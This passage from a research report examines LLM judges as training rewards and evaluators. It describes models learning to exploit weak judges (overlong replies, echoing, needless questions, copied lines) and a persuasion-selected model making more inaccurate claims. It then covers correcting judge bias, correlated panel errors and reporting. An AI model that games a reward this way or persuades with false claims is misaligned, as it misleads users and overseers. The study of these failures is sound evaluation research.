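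This method can catch a pattern only after it has appeared. Baldo and colleagues tried for a more permanent fix by retraining the reward model on a second task, writing a counsellor's replies to a patient. They added about 15,000 pairs that targeted the discovered flaws to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a counsellor model on its scores, the outside score again rose and then fell, and most of the flaws were new.

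Training a judge on human choices therefore doesn't make it safe to use as a reward. The LitBench judge was one of the most accurate on its own benchmark, at 78%, but the model trained on its scores still learned to exploit it. The screenwriters' judge scored only 68% on a different test, yet people preferred the stories written by the model trained on its scores. The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer couldn't have used either to tell which judge was safer to train on.

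### Exploits in everyday conversation

Prompted judges can fail in the same way, even when they are given a correct answer. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge compared each attempt with the line a person had written, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. In one version of the training, the model reasoned before answering.

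| Model | Judge's reward, out of 2 | Log-probability of the real line | Chosen over the real line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained on the judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Trained to imitate real lines | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained to predict real lines, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

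The log-probability measures how much probability each model assigned to what the person actually said, and values closer to zero are better. For the last column, two people compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones without knowing which were which. The version with the highest reward was the worst at predicting human speech.

The judge-trained models had learned several ways to raise their scores:

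- writing very long replies
- repeating details of the conversation back to the speaker
- asking unnecessary questions
- putting alternative replies in parentheses
- copying recent lines word for word

Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks, but others replaced them.

Gandhi and colleagues found that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. This suggests that a better judge is harder to fool, but the model had learned its tricks against the weak judge. Training against Opus would have rewarded tricks that exploited Opus's own errors, but the researchers did not do this because of Opus's cost and usage limits.

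The training judge was the same 3B model as the writer. Its scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Opus's scores, and Opus's had a correlation above 0.5 with people's, but this did not guarantee that the training judge agreed with people. If two correlations are exactly 0.5, the third can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

### When a model also measures the improvement

A model scores EQ-Bench, so it is not as independent a check as a panel of readers would be. The table shows who or what scored the outside measure in each study.

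| Study | Outside measure | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Greetings that reach a pass mark | Trained human evaluators |
| Li and colleagues | Story comparisons | Human annotators |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Choice between real and generated lines | Two people |
| Baldo and colleagues, stories | EQ-Bench | GLM 5.2 |
| Baldo and colleagues, counselling | MindEval | GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
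| Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard, a set of chat prompts | Four models |

If the judge that supplies the reward and the judge that scores the benchmark share a bias, training can raise both scores without improving the writing. A shared bias is plausible because model judges tend to prefer machine text. In the last study in the table, the four judges preferred the model trained with the new reward by an average of 52% to 39%. Because those judges were also models, this is weaker evidence of improvement than the human comparisons of stories.

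The evaluation is more circular for Dynalize on stories, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties used in training and scored the benchmark. Training removed what GLM penalized, so some of the final 5.7-point lead could reflect GLM's own preferences. Two other judges rescored the counselling conversations and found leads at least as large as GLM's. No other judge rescored the stories, and no human readers compared them.

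The decline under the reward model alone is more convincing. GLM wasn't used in that training, so there is no particular reason to expect its scores to be biased downward, and any bias it shared with the reward model would have tended to hide a decline. GLM might give low scores to qualities that Reddit voters enjoy. The 58.9 peak is also the highest of several noisy scores, so the true fall may be smaller than four points. But the spread of "galactic" to nearly every story was measured by counting words, which doesn't depend on any judge's taste.

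### Rewards based on what people did

A reward can also come from measured effects on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 such conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind.

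They used this reward model to choose replies, without retraining the model that wrote them. At each turn, that model produced at least 12 candidates, and participants saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the 100-draft example on a smaller scale. With open models, choosing replies this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the change rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

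With leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much. The third row of the draft table also shows that selection gains little when quality varies little.

The improvement was real, because it was measured from participants' answers rather than a judge's opinion of the messages. But with the open models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. GPT-4o with web search rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

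The loss of accuracy was much larger when all the settings favoured persuasion, including the choice of model and a prompt to supply plenty of facts. In these conditions, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. These figures combine several changes, so the reward model is responsible for only part of the increase.

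Giving people more information seems to have been the main thing that persuaded them, and the inaccurate claims may have been a side effect. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If the errors are a side effect, a separate accuracy check might remove many of them without making the model much less persuasive. The reward model can't provide that check, because a false claim that changes someone's mind counts as a success in its training data.

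Meta's AdLlama has a similar limitation. Its reward and its live test were both based on clicks, so the 6.7% gain was in the behaviour the training was meant to increase. The reported significance level (p = 0.03) is consistent with a true gain of about 1% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues say the real goal is purchases, but these are too rare to give a clear training signal. An ad that draws clicks from curious people with no interest in buying would still earn a high reward.

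Advertisers also checked AdLlama's suggestions by deciding which to use, edit or ignore, a step that a fully automatic loop lacks. They created 18.5% more ad variations than advertisers given the imitation model, which suggests that they liked what AdLlama wrote.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train RELATE, a newer ad-writing model. On a live advertising platform, it produced a statistically significant improvement in a rate that counts conversions, such as purchases, as well as clicks.

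### Does a shared judge make writing more uniform?

If many developers train their models on similar judges, those models might all learn to write the same way. The galactic stories show that a fixed reward can make one model's work more uniform, but not that different models would become more alike.

A related worry is that training narrows a model's taste as well as its writing. As a judge, the model would then reward familiar prose, making the next generation of models write even more predictably. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of open 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Saved versions from each stage of training wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

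The writing did become more predictable. As measured by a model from the other family, stories by the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising per word or word fragment, and those by the trained versions of Zephyr were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of the change came when the models learned to imitate example answers. The next stage, training on pairs ranked by preference, made the stories no more predictable to the outside model, so preference training doesn't seem to be the main cause for these two families.

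The models' preferences as judges hardly changed after training. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two stories was better, the estimated increase in preference for the more predictable story was less than one percentage point for every trained version. Because the test used only ten prompts, an increase of about five points is still possible on the pairs that differed most.

Training made the judges more sensitive to length and presentation order, and the trained versions could no longer answer reliably when asked which story was "more creative". One Zephyr version, when asked this, chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. Using that judge's scores as a reward could train a model to write nonsense. Every version passed the same check when asked which story was "better".

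These are small, older models, and predictable stories can still differ from one another. A reward can also encourage variety. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used one to train models to write more diverse stories. To test the claim directly, researchers could train several unrelated models once with a shared judge and once with different judges, then compare how similar the models' stories became in each case.

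## What a judge's scores can support in an evaluation

A judge whose scores are unsafe to use for training can still be useful for measuring finished work, because finished work doesn't change in response to the scores. Someone comparing two story-writing systems needs the overall result to be correct, even if some verdicts on individual pairs of stories are wrong. Random mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons. If the mistakes favour one system, however, they don't average out, and extra comparisons make the wrong answer look more certain.

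### From an observed win rate to a true one

Suppose readers prefer system A's story to system B's in a share $\theta$ of pairs, and the judge agrees with readers 73% of the time, whichever system they prefer. The judge picks A when readers prefer A and it is right, or when readers prefer B and it is wrong. The win rate it reports for A is therefore

$$p = 0.73\,\theta + 0.27\,(1-\theta) = 0.27 + 0.46\,\theta$$

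If the judge picks A in 60% of pairs, $\theta$ is (0.60 − 0.27) / 0.46, or about 72%. Errors like these pull every win rate towards 50%, so the raw figure understates A's lead. With enough comparisons, they can't make the worse system look better.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a more general formula, which dates from 1978 and came from medical screening. If the judge is right a share $q_A$ of the time when readers prefer A and $q_B$ when they prefer B, then

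$$\theta = \frac{p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}$$

In each row below, the judge picks A in 60% of pairs, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ average 73%.

| Right when readers prefer A | Right when readers prefer B | A's true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 72% |
| 85% | 61% | 46% |
| 61% | 85% | 98% |

If the judge favours A's writing, and is right 85% of the time when A's text is better but only 61% when B's is, then a 60% win rate for A means that B is slightly ahead. Correcting that rate with the judge's average accuracy of 73% would raise it to 72% and make the error worse. Such a bias is quite likely when one text is written by a human and the other by a machine, or when one system is related to the judge.

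A judge's scores can rank two models in the wrong order, even after a correction for the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so checking its error rates on each model would have shown that this assumption was wrong.

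On maths, the same check gave no clear warning. The two models were practically tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a range that excluded zero. When two systems are close, a small difference in how the judge treats them is enough to produce a false winner.

Removing a known bias without human labels can also make a judge less accurate. Many judges favour long answers, but people may prefer the longer texts too. On one set of news summaries where people did, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

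Even with the right error rates, the formula improves on human labels only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose 200 human labels supply the error rates for the 73% judge, which then compares 1,000 pairs. The corrected win rate of 72% has a 95% range of roughly 57% to 87%. The 200 human labels alone would give a narrower range, about 65% to 78%. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that is equally accurate for both systems must be right at least 85% of the time before the formula can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

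### Correcting many scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a weak judge. It starts with an estimate from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to make that estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a refined version of the method more precise than the 1978 formula.

Suppose the judge compares 2,000 pairs and picks A in 60% of them. People label 200 of these pairs, chosen at random, and pick A in 52%. On the same 200 pairs, the judge picks A in 61%. The estimate is

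$$\text{human rate} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's rate on all pairs} - \text{judge's rate on labelled pairs})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this gives 52 + (60 − 61) = 51%. The judge's verdicts show only that the labelled pairs favoured A slightly more than the rest did. The refined version chooses $\lambda$ from the data and gives a weak judge less weight. If the judge agrees with people on 73% of the labelled pairs, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.45 and the estimate is 51.5%, plus or minus six points. The raw verdicts would have given a range of 58% to 62%, making A look clearly better.

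The precision depends mainly on the number of human labels, $m$. If judge verdicts are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human labels and $\rho$ is their correlation with the judge's verdicts. The table applies this to a win rate near 50%, with an unlimited supply of verdicts.

| Human labels | Margin of error, human labels alone | With a 73% judge | With an 85% judge |
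|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±12.3 | ±9.9 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±8.7 | ±7.0 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±6.2 | ±4.9 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 |

The 73% judge makes 100 human labels worth about 127, and the 85% judge makes them worth about 196. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a judge is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The 73% judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.21, just above the lower threshold. A judge needs an accuracy of about 82% to reach 0.4. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5's scores for persuasive messages had a correlation of 0.17 with human scores, which would make 100 human labels worth only 103.

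The method assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs under evaluation, so labels left over from an earlier system or another genre are unsuitable. Lee and colleagues show that the method is biased if A's true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the rest. Their own formula still works when the win rates differ, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Labelling a new random sample for each comparison avoids both problems but takes more work. The labels must also come from people whose judgements the evaluation is meant to reflect, since the correction moves the score towards the labellers' judgements.

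Some researchers instead check that a judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small, consistent bias can produce a statistically significant difference between systems that are equally good.

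### The effect of question headlines

For ads and headlines, past experiments can replace human labels. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used them to correct a model's forecast of an average effect. They took 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions. They then used other tests to learn how such predictions related to real click rates, and adjusted the averages accordingly. The adjustment also used the headline's length, the week of the test and the number of headlines tested.

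| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Adjusted with a straight-line fit | −0.056 | 48% |
| Adjusted with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Adjusted with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions got the direction right but underestimated the size by more than half. On survey experiments, however, GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two, so an uncorrected forecast is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

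The remaining errors of the two flexible methods, boosted trees and the random forest, are small enough to be due to chance, but the better of the two still misses about a third of the measured effect. Persson and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that these methods close the gap.

The adjustment depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's prediction and the other information together account for every way a question affects clicks. If questions annoy readers in a way that the prediction doesn't reflect, the adjusted figure will miss part of the effect. The second is that predictions and clicks have the same relationship in the new data as in the old. Past experiments can disprove these assumptions but can't prove that they hold for a new kind of message. Persson and colleagues therefore call tests on model responses "correct only by assumption".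 They favour a small trial on people first, and a larger one when a wrong choice would have serious consequences or the message is unlike earlier ones.

### Why extra votes add so little

Averaging ten predictions brought GPT-4o mini's estimate closer to the real effect, and most of the gain came from the first few. Averaging reduces random variation between a model's answers, but it doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time.

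Suppose each of $n$ votes has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two votes have a correlation of $r$. The error of their average then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

If the votes were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of votes. That comparison gives the formula applied earlier to Dooskin's 15 experts, by which $n$ correlated votes are worth

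$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 16 votes and a correlation of 0.47, this is 16 / 8.05, or about 2. A hundred such votes would be worth 2.1, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.47 = 2.13. In Dooskin's study of web pages, the correlation between votes ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 across three judges.

Those figures measure agreement between votes, and accurate judges agree partly because they are right about the same things. Correlations between their errors are a better guide to how independent the judges are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured them for 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*,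 tested small open models and leading commercial ones on pairs of chatbot answers.

| Panel | Votes | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations for product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

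The three commercial models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, because the leading models' errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as among Google's Gemini models. These panels did not judge stories or ads, so the exact figures may not apply to that kind of work.

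A panel sometimes beats its best member, but not always. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat all nine together, and on one dataset it was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The product-data panel did beat each of its members. A panel with more independent errors isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined small open models with six leading ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three commercial models alone.

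Shared errors also distort significance tests. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether one group of answers was better. On one type of question, treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once. On maths questions, the choice of test hardly ever mattered. Counting each pair once is the right approach, but it doesn't remove a bias that favours one system across all the pairs.

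### What each use requires

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on what its scores will be used to decide. The table shows how a judge with 73% accuracy would do at three tasks if its errors were otherwise random.

| Use | Example | Result with a 73% judge |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding weak drafts | Drop the fifth with the lowest scores | Drops about two thirds of the worst tenth and fewer than 1% of the best tenth |
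| Ranking distant systems | A truly wins 80% of pairs | Reports 64%, which takes about 100 comparisons to confirm as a lead |
| Ranking close systems | A truly wins 55% of pairs | Reports 52%, which takes about 3,700 comparisons to confirm |

Discarding weak drafts is the least demanding use of a judge's scores, because the judge only has to avoid confusing very good work with very bad work. The figures assume that quality and errors both follow bell curves. A judge that consistently underrates experimental fiction would discard nearly all of it, so someone should read a sample of the rejected drafts.

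When two systems are far apart, a moderately accurate judge can identify the better one unless its bias is large. Suppose the judge is right $(73 + d)\%$ of the time when readers prefer B and $(73 - d)\%$ of the time when they prefer A. A's reported win rate is then $d$ points lower than it would be with an unbiased judge. If A truly wins 80% of pairs, a bias of about 14 points would be needed to hide its lead, but if A truly wins 55%, just over two points would be enough.

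Few judges of creative work are likely to be that even-handed, so ranking close systems requires human labels on those particular systems. About 780 human verdicts would be enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. If that is too many to collect, the two systems are too close to separate with the labels available.

Forecasting the size of an effect is even more demanding. An advertiser deciding whether a new message is worth its cost needs to know how many more people will click or buy, which a win rate doesn't show. The forecast has to come from a model calibrated on real experiments with similar messages, and even then a live trial is safer. Accepting only a judge's most confident verdicts is still unproven as a solution, because Dooskin's test of this on new web pages was too small to be conclusive.

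### What to disclose

Reporting is often poor. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers introducing AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Fiedler's checklist for judged evaluations covers whether the results are raw or corrected, how the correction works, the judge's error rates for each system, and which sources of randomness the error margins include. If the error rates are poor or uneven, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

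For creative and persuasive work, a report should also give:

- the exact model, prompt and criteria, and whether the judge is related to any of the systems
- whether the judge saw each pair in both orders, and how ties counted
- who supplied the human labels or what behaviour the outcome data recorded
- how many items had human labels, how the researchers chose them, and how often the labellers agreed
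- the number of separate texts or pairs, not just the number of votes

The labels used to test the judge should be different from those used to improve its prompt, though Arawjo says this is rare. The people who supply the labels shouldn't see the judge's scores before labeling, a rule in DeShong and colleagues' plan for expert grading.

In the example with 2,000 pairs, "A won 60% of comparisons" would be true but misleading. A fair report would state that the judge picked A in 60% of the 2,000 pairs, that readers picked A in 52% of a random sample of 200, and that the corrected win rate is 51.5%, plus or minus about six points. It would conclude that the evaluation found no clear difference between the two systems.
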